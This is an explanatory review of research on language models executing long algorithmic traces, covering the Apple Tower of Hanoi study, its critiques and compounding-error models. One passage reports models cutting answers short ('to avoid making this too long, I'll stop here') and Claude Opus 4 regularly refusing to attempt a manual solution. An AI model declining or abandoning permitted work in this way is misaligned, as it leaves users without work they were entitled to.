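Gemini's accuracy was about the same whether the symbols were Roman letters, digits, Greek letters or characters such as @ and #. The accuracy of most other models varied with the symbols. Increasing m, the number of symbols deleted per step, had no clear effect on Gemini's accuracy up to m = 9, but accuracy began to decline at m = 10 and was close to zero above 15. The rule is no more complicated at m = 15 than at m = 2, so the difficulty seems to be counting off the right number of symbols.

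Wu and colleagues also argue that the benchmark predicts general reasoning ability. Across 12 models, the pass rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the average score on two mathematics tests and one science test. The link is probably weaker than that, because the 12 exclude several models in the paper's own results that don't fit the pattern. For example, o3-mini scored 87.3% on the AIME mathematics competition but passed only 7% of the tag systems, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 52.0% on AIME and passed 82%.

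### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Using arbitrary letters rules out recall, but it doesn't test what happens when the right step conflicts with something the model has learned. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) create that conflict in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They give a model a program in a small C-like language and formal rules that define every symbol, and then change the rules. In one version, common symbols swap meanings, so "+" subtracts and 5 + 2 is 3. In another, they replace the symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which is rare in training data, and define each letter in the rules.

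The study tested 11 leading models. With the normal meanings, the best models gave the right final values for up to 90% of programs. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points with changed meanings and more complex programs. Writing the full trace was much harder, and only a few models got any traces right. The best of them got 35% right.

These results are strong evidence that models don't reliably follow the rules they are given, but length could be a reason as well as recall. The hardest programs have a median length of 794 lines, and the trace task requires a long answer. The rare script also lengthens the prompts because models split its letters into several tokens, so the median program written by a person grows from 81 tokens to 142.

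*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up experiment that removed two of these difficulties. Models only had to predict whether a program runs without error and, if not, which rule it breaks, and each new symbol took up one token. The researchers made the faulty programs by adding one of five errors, such as a division by zero, to working ones. The models still did especially badly when symbols traded meanings or were unfamiliar, so long answers and split symbols can't be the whole explanation. All the models were open-source, and the strongest closed models of 2026 might do better.

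## Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

One of the most widely discussed tests of step-by-step execution uses a puzzle, Tower of Hanoi, instead of a program. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models stopped solving the puzzle at around eight disks, and that putting the algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Critics soon objected that the experiment had partly measured other things, such as limits on output length. The Apple team responded in a revised version of the paper.

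### The puzzle and its recursive solution

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack from the first peg to the third. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another, and a disk may never lie on a smaller one.

The standard solution is recursive and works by solving smaller versions of the puzzle. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the N − 1 disks on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves, then

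M(N) = 2 · M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(N) = 2^N − 1.

Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the work. With disk 1 as the smallest and the pegs numbered from 0 to 2, the solution for three disks is:

| Move | Disk | From peg | To peg | Peg 0 afterwards | Peg 1 afterwards | Peg 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 2 | | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
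| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 1 | |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | | 2 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | | 3 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | | | 3 2 1 |

The largest disk moves only once, at move 4. The first three moves take the smaller disks to the spare peg, and the last three put them on top of the largest disk.

### Apple's experiment

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Checker Jumping, one of the three, starts with a row of N red checkers, an empty square and N blue checkers, and the two colours have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump forward into it over one checker of the other colour, but it can't move backward. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.

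The researchers mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, including their thinking. The answer was a list of moves such as [1, 0, 2], which means "move disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2". A simulator carried out the moves, and the attempt failed if any move was illegal or the final position didn't match the goal.

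Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect on five disks, which need 31 moves. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, put Claude's accuracy at less than 80% with seven disks and almost zero with eight. In Checker Jumping, the collapse came at about four checkers per side, or 24 moves. The reasoning models' chains of thought got longer as the puzzles grew but shortened again near the point of collapse, which Shojaee and colleagues took as a sign of a fundamental limit.

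Their simulator is more lenient than whole-trace accuracy because it checks whether moves are legal but not whether they follow the algorithm. Unless all the disks are on one peg, a Tower of Hanoi position has three legal moves, and the algorithm takes only one of them. A model could depart from the algorithm, make unnecessary legal moves, and still succeed. Its first illegal move may therefore come well after its first departure from the algorithm. The answer format also leaves out the state, so the model has to keep track of the pegs in its thinking or without writing them down.

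### Adding the algorithm to the prompt

Shojaee and colleagues then repeated the test with the algorithm added to the prompt as pseudocode, an informal program in English-like lines. They told the model it could use the algorithm as a scratchpad. They expected this to help, because finding a solution should take far more computation than following one. But accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before in both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead authors, cited this result to Marcus as a reason the study was about more than solving the puzzle.

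Lawrence Chan (2025) reran part of the experiment in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. Chan argues that the models already know the famous Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so supplying it gives them no new information, and that they struggle to carry it out by hand for hundreds of steps. Chan agrees with the Apple team that the problem is execution, but this explanation makes the lack of improvement much less surprising.

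The pseudocode is also hard to follow by hand. Because it is recursive, a model tracing eight disks has to open eight nested calls before the first disk moves. Each call gives the pegs different roles, and the model has to return to each call later. When Zheng and colleagues got GPT-4 to follow long algorithms, they used explicit "go to" instructions and reminders to write values down. Apple's prompt has only a note to track the top disk on each peg.

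In reply to the point about familiarity, Shojaee and colleagues cite Checker Jumping, which is less well known and needs fewer moves. If supplying the Tower of Hanoi algorithm didn't help only because the models already knew it, supplying pseudocode for Checker Jumping should have helped, and it didn't. But the Checker Jumping pseudocode describes a backtracking search, which tries every legal move in turn and goes back whenever it gets stuck, so it doesn't specify which moves to make.

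With two checkers per side, for example, the search starts from R R _ B B. The first legal move it finds gives R _ R B B, and the next gives _ R R B B. No checker can move from there, so the search has to undo the last move and try another. Chan points out that the number of steps in this kind of search grows exponentially with the number of checkers, although the solution stays fairly short. A model that followed the pseudocode faithfully would have to write far more than the 24 moves that solve the puzzle with four checkers per side. The Checker Jumping result is therefore weak evidence that models can't carry out prescribed steps.

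Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran a better test of Tower of Hanoi with a rule that needs no recursion. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the rightmost 1, whose position from the right gives the disk to move. Moves 1 to 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100 in binary, so they move disks 1, 2, 1 and 3, as in the table above. They always used ten disks but asked only for the first c moves, which let them lengthen the run without changing the puzzle. They also labelled the disks in random order so that a memorized list of moves would be useless.

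Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, usually with 200 samples for each length. Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better than the other two, but accuracy collapsed on long runs for all three. They attribute this to small errors that build up during execution rather than to a failure of reasoning. The random labels make the task somewhat harder than the original because they add a lookup to every move, but the result is still much stronger evidence than Apple's that a model can be given a simple, explicit algorithm and fail on a long run.

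### Output limits and early stopping

Some of the solutions were too long for the models to write. A move takes about ten tokens, so the final list alone needs:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could have succeeded with 13 disks or more. Shojaee and colleagues removed all sizes above 12 disks from the revised paper. Even 12 disks may be too many, because the prompt requires the complete list of moves whenever the model explores a solution in its thinking. A model that followed this instruction would write the list at least twice, using about 82,000 tokens.

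The limit can't explain the failures with eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move typically comes around move 40, or around move 50 according to another passage in their paper. By then the model has written only about 400 to 500 tokens of its list. With ten disks, the first error typically comes around move 100.

The best-known version of the objection, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and originally listed the model as first author. The comment spread widely as a rebuttal of Apple's work. Lawsen then explained, in a post that Kellogg (2025) quotes in *Bluesky Thread*, that it was "intended as obvious satire". The Decoder reported that Lawsen called it a joke filled with errors, and Marcus emphasized this in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. As late as November 2025, Shin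 (2025) had to add a correction to the write-up of a machine learning journal club that had discussed the comment as genuine research.

Some of the comment's arguments are sound regardless of why Lawsen published them, but its original calculation of the output limit was wrong. Lawsen assumed that a model writes out the complete list of moves at every step, so the number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves. This put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models collapsed. Others pointed out that models don't write their solutions this way. In the revised comment, Lawsen puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks and concedes that most models collapsed well before it.

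Lawsen now argues that the models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. One output from someone else's replication contains the sentence "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Chan saw similar behaviour. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then printed a wrong list of moves without working through it. In the chatbot app, Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to attempt the manual solution.

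This is a good explanation for the shorter chains of thought on large puzzles, and it doesn't require a fundamental limit. The Apple team's point about early errors doesn't rule it out, since a list written without working would also tend to go wrong early. But Chan saw this behaviour only from nine disks upwards, so the explanation doesn't account for the failures with eight disks.

Later benchmarks can avoid the problem by design. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) sets the largest number of disks according to how much each model can write. It counts about 12 tokens per move and stops at eight disks for a model limited to 32,000 tokens. The answer then takes about 3,000 tokens, which leaves most of the limit for thinking.

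### Random sampling

Models normally choose each token at random, favoring likelier ones, so a long answer gives an unlikely wrong token many chances to appear. In an example from Lawsen's comment, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.9999, independently of the others, completes 10,000 tokens without an error about 37% of the time. The ten-disk answer is roughly 10,000 tokens long.

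However, a constant risk of error per move doesn't fit the Apple results. If the first error with eight disks comes at around move 50, the risk is roughly 2% per move. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks without error only about half the time (0.98³¹ ≈ 0.53), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect with five disks. Adding disks must therefore make even the early moves less reliable.

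Shojaee and colleagues tested the effect of sampling by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness. It failed with eight disks, whereas with ordinary sampling it got 18.2% right at that size and failed completely only at nine. Sampling also helped in Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, where the model got 44.1% right with four blocks but collapsed at that size without sampling. The researchers conclude that randomness isn't the main cause of the collapse.

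They are probably right, but the Tower of Hanoi runs at temperature zero add less evidence than they seem to. Each number of disks has only one starting position, and at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, so any number of runs at one size amounts to little more than one attempt. A model that succeeds with eight disks less than a fifth of the time would probably fail a single attempt anyway.

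### Unsolvable river crossings

Shojaee and colleagues mistakenly included unsolvable versions of another of the four puzzles, River Crossing, and counted every attempt at them as a failure. In this puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. For larger puzzles, the researchers used a boat that holds three people, which makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs.

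The revised paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say they made the change because larger puzzles need a boat for four, which alters the structure of the problem. They maintain that their main finding stands, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings.

This reply is fair about the collapse, but the three-pair puzzle tests whether models can find a solution, since nobody gave them an algorithm for it. Chan found that models did much better on the same puzzle under its more common names, "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". Sometimes the final answer was right even though the chain of thought had failed to reach it, which suggests the model had memorized the solution.

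Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with only solvable puzzles, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, the largest of which takes about 200 crossings. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. The bigger boat allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. With the smaller boat, the model has to search for one of very few workable sequences. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, as Lawsen also argued. Shojaee and colleagues now write that they mostly use size to compare results within one puzzle, not between puzzles.

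Lawsen raised a related problem with Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a solution of any length, but the simulator accepted any valid one. The prompt printed in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest solution.

### Whether a working program should count

Models that fail to write out the moves can still write a program that prints them. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua function that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. In the comment, Lawsen reports "very high accuracy", with each answer under 5,000 tokens, but gives no exact figures and acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm statistics. The claim is plausible because the recursive program is only a few lines long and appears in many textbooks.

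Lawsen concludes that the models understand the solution and that the Apple test mostly measures typing. Chan, who makes the argument more carefully, doubts that a person could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and would write a script instead, as the models do. Chan thinks that knowing when to use a program is part of intelligence, and that a fair test of an AI system should include the tools chatbots normally have. Chan accepts that there may be a real limit on executing hundreds or thousands of steps by hand, but considers this very different from saying that language models can't reason in a general way.

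Shojaee and colleagues reply that they already know the answer to the puzzle and want to learn how the model works through it. They compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, even though software could do it instantly. Like Markeeva and colleagues, they worry that a model may produce a correct program from memory. They also argue that a model needs the same careful sequential thinking to write complex code or coordinate several tools.

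Each side is right about its own test. To write the Lua function, the model has to know the algorithm, but the computer makes all 32,767 moves. The function therefore can't show that the model could have made those moves itself, which is what the Apple team had tested. Equally, a failure to make them doesn't show that the model lacks the idea behind the solution or would fail at other kinds of reasoning. The claim that a model must be able to execute steps carefully by hand to write good code is also doubtful. In experiments by Tong and colleagues, models often wrote correct programs and then got the wrong answer when they simulated them.

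The next generation of models also did worse without tools. Srivastava and colleagues report that on BeyondBench, whose 44 tasks include Tower of Hanoi, removing tools lowered overall accuracy by about 17% for GPT-5 and about 44% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

### Shorter requests and newer models

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. They used puzzles with three to ten disks, again with ten attempts at each size. Each request gave the position where the previous answer had ended and asked for a fixed number of further moves. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks up.

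In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. This worked less well, and problems began at just four disks. In most of these attempts, the two copies made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

These results show that a shorter answer isn't enough by itself. They are less informative about execution, because the prompts closely followed Apple's standard ones, in which the model has to find the moves itself. Starting from the middle of a solution may make this harder, since the model has to work out from the position of the disks which part of the recursion comes next. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, by asking models for one move at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues therefore go too far when they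 conclude that the puzzle's structure is too complex for current reasoning models.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested more recent models on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, using o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort and the thinking versions of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. They put the best strategy in the prompt and had the model write the full position after every move. Models generally did better when they made each move in a separate request than when they wrote the whole solution in one response, so newer models still had trouble with long answers. GPT-5.2 at low effort is much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, which may be able to solve larger towers in one response.

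Writing the positions also made it possible to tell two kinds of error apart. In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's mistakes were mainly wrong moves, even though it had the strategy. In Checker Jumping, it usually chose the right move but then copied the board wrongly, often by leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour. Apple's simulator couldn't have found the second kind directly, because the answers it checked contained only moves.

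In Checker Jumping, the models Apple tested failed at around four checkers per side. With one move per request and an added method for correcting errors, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 per side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. Much of the improvement may come from the method and not from the model. Pushkin and Abbé's prompt also describes which positions lead to a dead end, so the model can choose a safe move directly, whereas Apple's pseudocode left models to find the dead ends by trial and error.

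## Why long traces break down

A longer trace gives the model more chances to make a mistake, so accuracy should fall with length even if every step is equally easy. A short formula predicts how fast. Several groups have compared this prediction with results on tasks where the model has the full procedure, as when Apple put the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy falls faster than predicted on some tasks and much more slowly on others.

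### Compounding errors

Suppose a model gets every step right with probability p. It then completes t steps without an error with probability p × p × … × p, or p^t. The half-way point H, which is the horizon length at a level of one half, follows from this:

p^H = 0.5, so H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Step accuracy p | Half-way point | Chance of 100 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 steps | 0.003% |
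| 0.99 | about 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.999 | about 693 steps | 90% |
| 0.9999 | about 6,931 steps | 99% |

When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so a model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can trace about ten times as many steps.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. It also assumes that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the run.

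People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes the pessimistic argument that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made in 2023. He argued that if each token has even a 1% chance of being wrong, long outputs are doomed. Sinha and colleagues emphasize how much small improvements in accuracy help. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the half-way point from 69 steps to 138. They use this to explain how progress on short tests can seem to slow down while models complete increasingly long tasks. The evaluation group METR had estimated that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. However, METR measures length by how long a task takes a person, not by the number of steps.

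### A running sum

To test the assumptions, Sinha and colleagues designed a task with nothing to plan and nothing to remember from training. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and gives the new total. With four of the words from their sample prompt, a run goes like this:

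| Word | Number | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | 88 | 88 |
| coach | −31 | 57 |
| doubt | −64 | −7 |
| cable | −32 | −39 |

They ran Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion) 100 times each. The models had to answer without writing any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Under the formula, reaching 50% at turn 15 corresponds to a step accuracy of about 95%, well below Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the first turn.

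The models were nearly perfect, even over many turns, when they only had to look up numbers or add two of them. When they were given each number directly and had to add it to a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the state while doing something else. The rule against writing out intermediate steps probably contributed too, because the model had to look up a number and add it without first writing it down. Qwen3-8B sometimes broke this rule by writing a sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" in the space for the answer, which counted as an error.

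### Errors planted in the history

The models also got worse at individual steps as the runs went on. The researchers measured step accuracy, which counts a turn as correct if the new total follows from the previous one, even if that previous total was wrong. The decline therefore isn't just the result of earlier errors carrying forward.

Long traces probably break down for two reasons. The conversation gets longer, which often makes models less accurate, and it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that every total was correct in one condition and a chosen share was wrong in others. They then compared accuracy at turn 100, where the amount of text was about the same across conditions and only the number of errors differed.

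Even with a fully correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself does some harm. Their accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors in the history rose. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*. A model that sees its own past mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones, which contradicts the assumption that errors are independent.

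Larger models are less affected by length, but they still suffer from self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training teaches language models to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their prompts, including patterns of errors. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. A model's own mistakes might also affect it differently from the planted ones.

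Self-conditioning is different from carrying a wrong value forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process up to 400 records one at a time, with thinking switched off. For each record, the model wrote several items, including a count of the records so far. At one point after step 100, Serval changed the count in the model's previous answer to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one to the wrong number, so every later count was wrong even though its step accuracy was perfect. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

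Thinking before each answer removed the self-conditioning effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, may make a model less likely to continue the pattern in its context. The system also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, which leaves less old text to influence the next answer. The researchers read the thinking and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier totals. This suggests that the models added up the numbers again from the original words, which would protect them from earlier errors but take more work as the run gets longer.

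An ordinary chain of thought didn't have the same effect. Gemma 3 models still got worse when their histories contained flawed working that the researchers had generated with a program. Asking models to check their previous total before each turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks soon filled the context. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Removing old turns from the prompt worked better.

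### Horizons within a single answer

Thinking also lets a model take many more steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list whose numbers they could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without any written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond about six words. With thinking, the results for the leading models of 2025 were:

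| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These lengths are based on a stricter threshold than the usual 50%. If the compounding formula held, the 50% lengths would be about three times as long, and GPT-5's result would imply a step accuracy of about 99.99%.

But the test checks only the final sum, and addition can be done in any order. A model can add the numbers in groups, go over the list twice or correct a mistake before it answers, so 2,176 words don't necessarily mean 2,176 correct steps in a row. To make order matter more, the researchers replaced the numbers with two-by-two matrices (grids of numbers) and asked for their product. The pattern was similar, as the models couldn't multiply even two matrices without writing out their working, and thinking improved their results substantially.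 Because of the cost, the results for the leading models rest on only 20 to 50 runs each, so small differences, such as the one between Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, may not mean much.

Newer models may well go further on this task. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, on a different task. The model had to compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a code of 32 characters. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and carry four large numbers from each call to the next. One wrong digit changes the whole code, so a model can't guess the answer.

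The model produced a code in 34 runs, and the code was correct in 21 of them (62%). If every call were equally likely to go wrong, this would imply a step accuracy of about 99.8%. Another 71 runs ended without a code. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, but some were development runs that the researchers had stopped themselves, so the true rate is uncertain.

### Arithmetic procedures with up to 95 steps

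Panda and colleagues studied length on a larger scale, with 55,000 arithmetic procedures and 15 open models, from a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to Kimi-K2.5 with about a trillion. Each procedure starts with two numbers and builds new values from them, one operation at a time. Here is one of their examples, with inputs 8 and 7:

| Step | Instruction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S1 = 8, S2 = 7 | |
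| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 15 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 8 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 4 | S6 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 5 | S7 = S2 + S5 | 8 |

The procedures have between 5 and 95 steps. Some use a single operation throughout, and others mix addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The models' average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95.

This is a large drop, but much smaller than a constant step accuracy would predict. A score of 63% at 5 steps implies a step accuracy of p = 0.63^(1/5), or about 0.912. At 95 steps, the predicted score would be 0.912^95, or about 0.015%, which is less than a thousandth of the actual score.

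Averaging over very different models and tasks can produce this result even if the formula is right for each of them. Suppose half the runs have a step accuracy of 0.99 and the other half 0.80:

| Steps | Runs with p = 0.99 | Runs with p = 0.80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 33% | 64% |
| 25 | 78% | 0.4% | 39% |
| 95 | 38% | under 0.1% | 19% |

The averages at 5 and 95 steps are close to the real ones. Nearly all the unreliable runs have failed by step 25, so the average after that mostly reflects the reliable ones. A slow decline therefore doesn't mean that models make fewer errors late in a run.

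Over the whole benchmark, Mistral-7B scored 1.5% and gpt-oss-120b scored 60.0%. Models scored about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Some products are larger than 10^190, and the model's answer has to match the computer's after rounding to three decimal places. For those problems, the size of the numbers may be a greater obstacle than the length of the procedure.

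Another reason for the slow decline is that a longer procedure doesn't always require more correct steps. In the example above, S6 doesn't affect the final answer, so a model could get step 4 wrong, or skip it, and still get the final answer right.

Accuracy depends on the distance between related steps as well as their number. In the easiest version, a step needs only the previous value, apart from the inputs. When Panda and colleagues let steps use values from up to seven places back, average accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points. They compared only procedures with mixed operations, so a change in the type of arithmetic can't explain the loss. The model has to find the right value among several similar ones in its own text, and there are more of these when steps can use values from further back.

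### Why a single error rate often doesn't fit

Serval found a similar effect of distance within single runs. In the record-keeping task, Qwen3-8B also had to say whether it had seen a record's code before. Its error rate on this part rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to about 1.1% afterwards. The later steps were harder because a code from 150 or 300 records earlier can reappear only late in the run. The model missed 20 of 80 repeats at a distance of 150. When the original was only 5 or 40 records back, it missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half of the run and 4 of 100 in the second, so it hadn't become worse at these shorter distances.

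The model did, however, get worse at recognizing new codes as the trace went on. It wrongly reported a new code as a repeat once in 3,860 cases before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 cases after it. By then there were more old codes to confuse with the new one and more text, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The model made no mistakes in its count of the records in 8,000 steps. A single error rate for the whole task would hide these differences.

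Errors can also concentrate on a few steps of a single puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé measured the error rate at each position in Checker Jumping, again with the strategy in the prompt. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but a few were wrong more than half the time. This happened for o4-mini starting at 12 checkers per side and for GPT-5.2 at 15. The puzzle with 12 per side takes 168 moves, and one move with a 50% error rate halves the chance of success, no matter how reliable the other 167 are. The error-prone positions differed between models, so the difficulty of the moves alone doesn't explain them. By contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every position in Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks.

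*Beyond Exponential Decay* makes the same argument about tokens. If k of the n tokens in a text are difficult, with error rate e₁, and the rest have a much lower error rate e₂, then

chance of no error = (1 − e₁)^k × (1 − e₂)^(n−k).

When e₂ is close to zero, accuracy depends mainly on the number of difficult tokens, and much of a long text may add little risk of error. This fits traces, which contain many brackets, labels and unchanged values. It also helps explain why GPT-4o did far better on the long programs in L0-Bench than its score on short programs implied.

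Pushkin and Abbé also found a positive form of self-conditioning. When they asked GPT-5.2 for eight moves at a time, the later moves were much more reliable if the first was right. They suggest that a correct start keeps the model on a correct path. But they combined results from many positions, so a correct first move may also be a sign that the starting position was easy.

Accuracy can also fall faster than the formula predicts. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models on three repetitive tasks. One of them was to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. Accuracy stayed high for short inputs and then collapsed. The researchers compared 19 combinations of model and task, and a constant error rate fitted none of them. They describe the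 results with

accuracy = exp(−β · N · α^(N−1)),

where N is the length, β is the error rate per item for very short inputs, and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each extra item. If α is 1, this is the compounding formula again. The fitted values ranged from 1.003 to 1.10, and the half-way points from 7 items to 344. Three other curves fitted the data about equally well, so the results establish the steep drop but not this particular formula.

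Hou and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that early errors make later ones more likely. Their data can't show this, because they compare whole answers of different lengths and don't track errors within an answer. A long input might instead make every item harder, including the first. The Tower of Hanoi results suggest this, since models made errors in the early moves of an eight-disk puzzle that they rarely made with five disks. Each prompt in the letter-string task also contained ten problems, so models given 50-letter strings had to process 500 letters in one reply.

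The simple formula sometimes predicts accuracy well. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, none newer than early 2025, on tasks with 5 to 50 steps. In one task, the model tracks seven variables as their values change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on this task fit an accuracy of 0.987 per step, which predicts 52% at 50 steps (0.987^50), and it scored 55%.

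The fit is worse on their other tasks. When Claude rotated and rearranged a three-by-three grid, the fitted step accuracy was 0.929. That predicts 48% at 10 steps and 4% at 45, but Claude scored 25% and 15%. Each score comes from only 40 problems, but accuracy seems to drop quickly and then level off, as it would if some problems were much easier than others. In the third task, the model follows alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new link can change many others. Chapra and colleagues estimate Claude's half-way point on this task at 4.7 steps, which is an extrapolation because the shortest problems had 5 steps. Claude solved 35% of those.

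A half-way point is therefore a useful summary of one model's performance on one task, but a poor predictor of results at other lengths or on other tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines as tasks get longer.

### Missing answers, early stops and skipped steps

Many long runs fail without an obvious calculation error. In the study by Panda and colleagues, the share of responses with a readable final answer fell by about 25 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps. Missing answers can explain at most a little over half of the 43-point drop in accuracy, so the rest must come from wrong answers. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters lost 61 points in readable answers, while gpt-oss-120b lost 13.

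Some models gave an answer too early. In one printed response, Mistral-7B first answers 12, then works through the example above and correctly reaches 8, but finishes by giving 12 again. Models very rarely corrected a first answer. Counting a response as right if any of its answers was correct, instead of only the first, barely changed the average. This supports the formula's second assumption to some extent, but a model may still have corrected mistakes in its working before it gave any answer.

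The position of an answer in a response is a poor guide to whether the model skipped the work. Qwen3-4B often wrote all the steps and then the answer within the first 200 tokens but continued for a long time afterward, so the answer came early relative to the response's full length.

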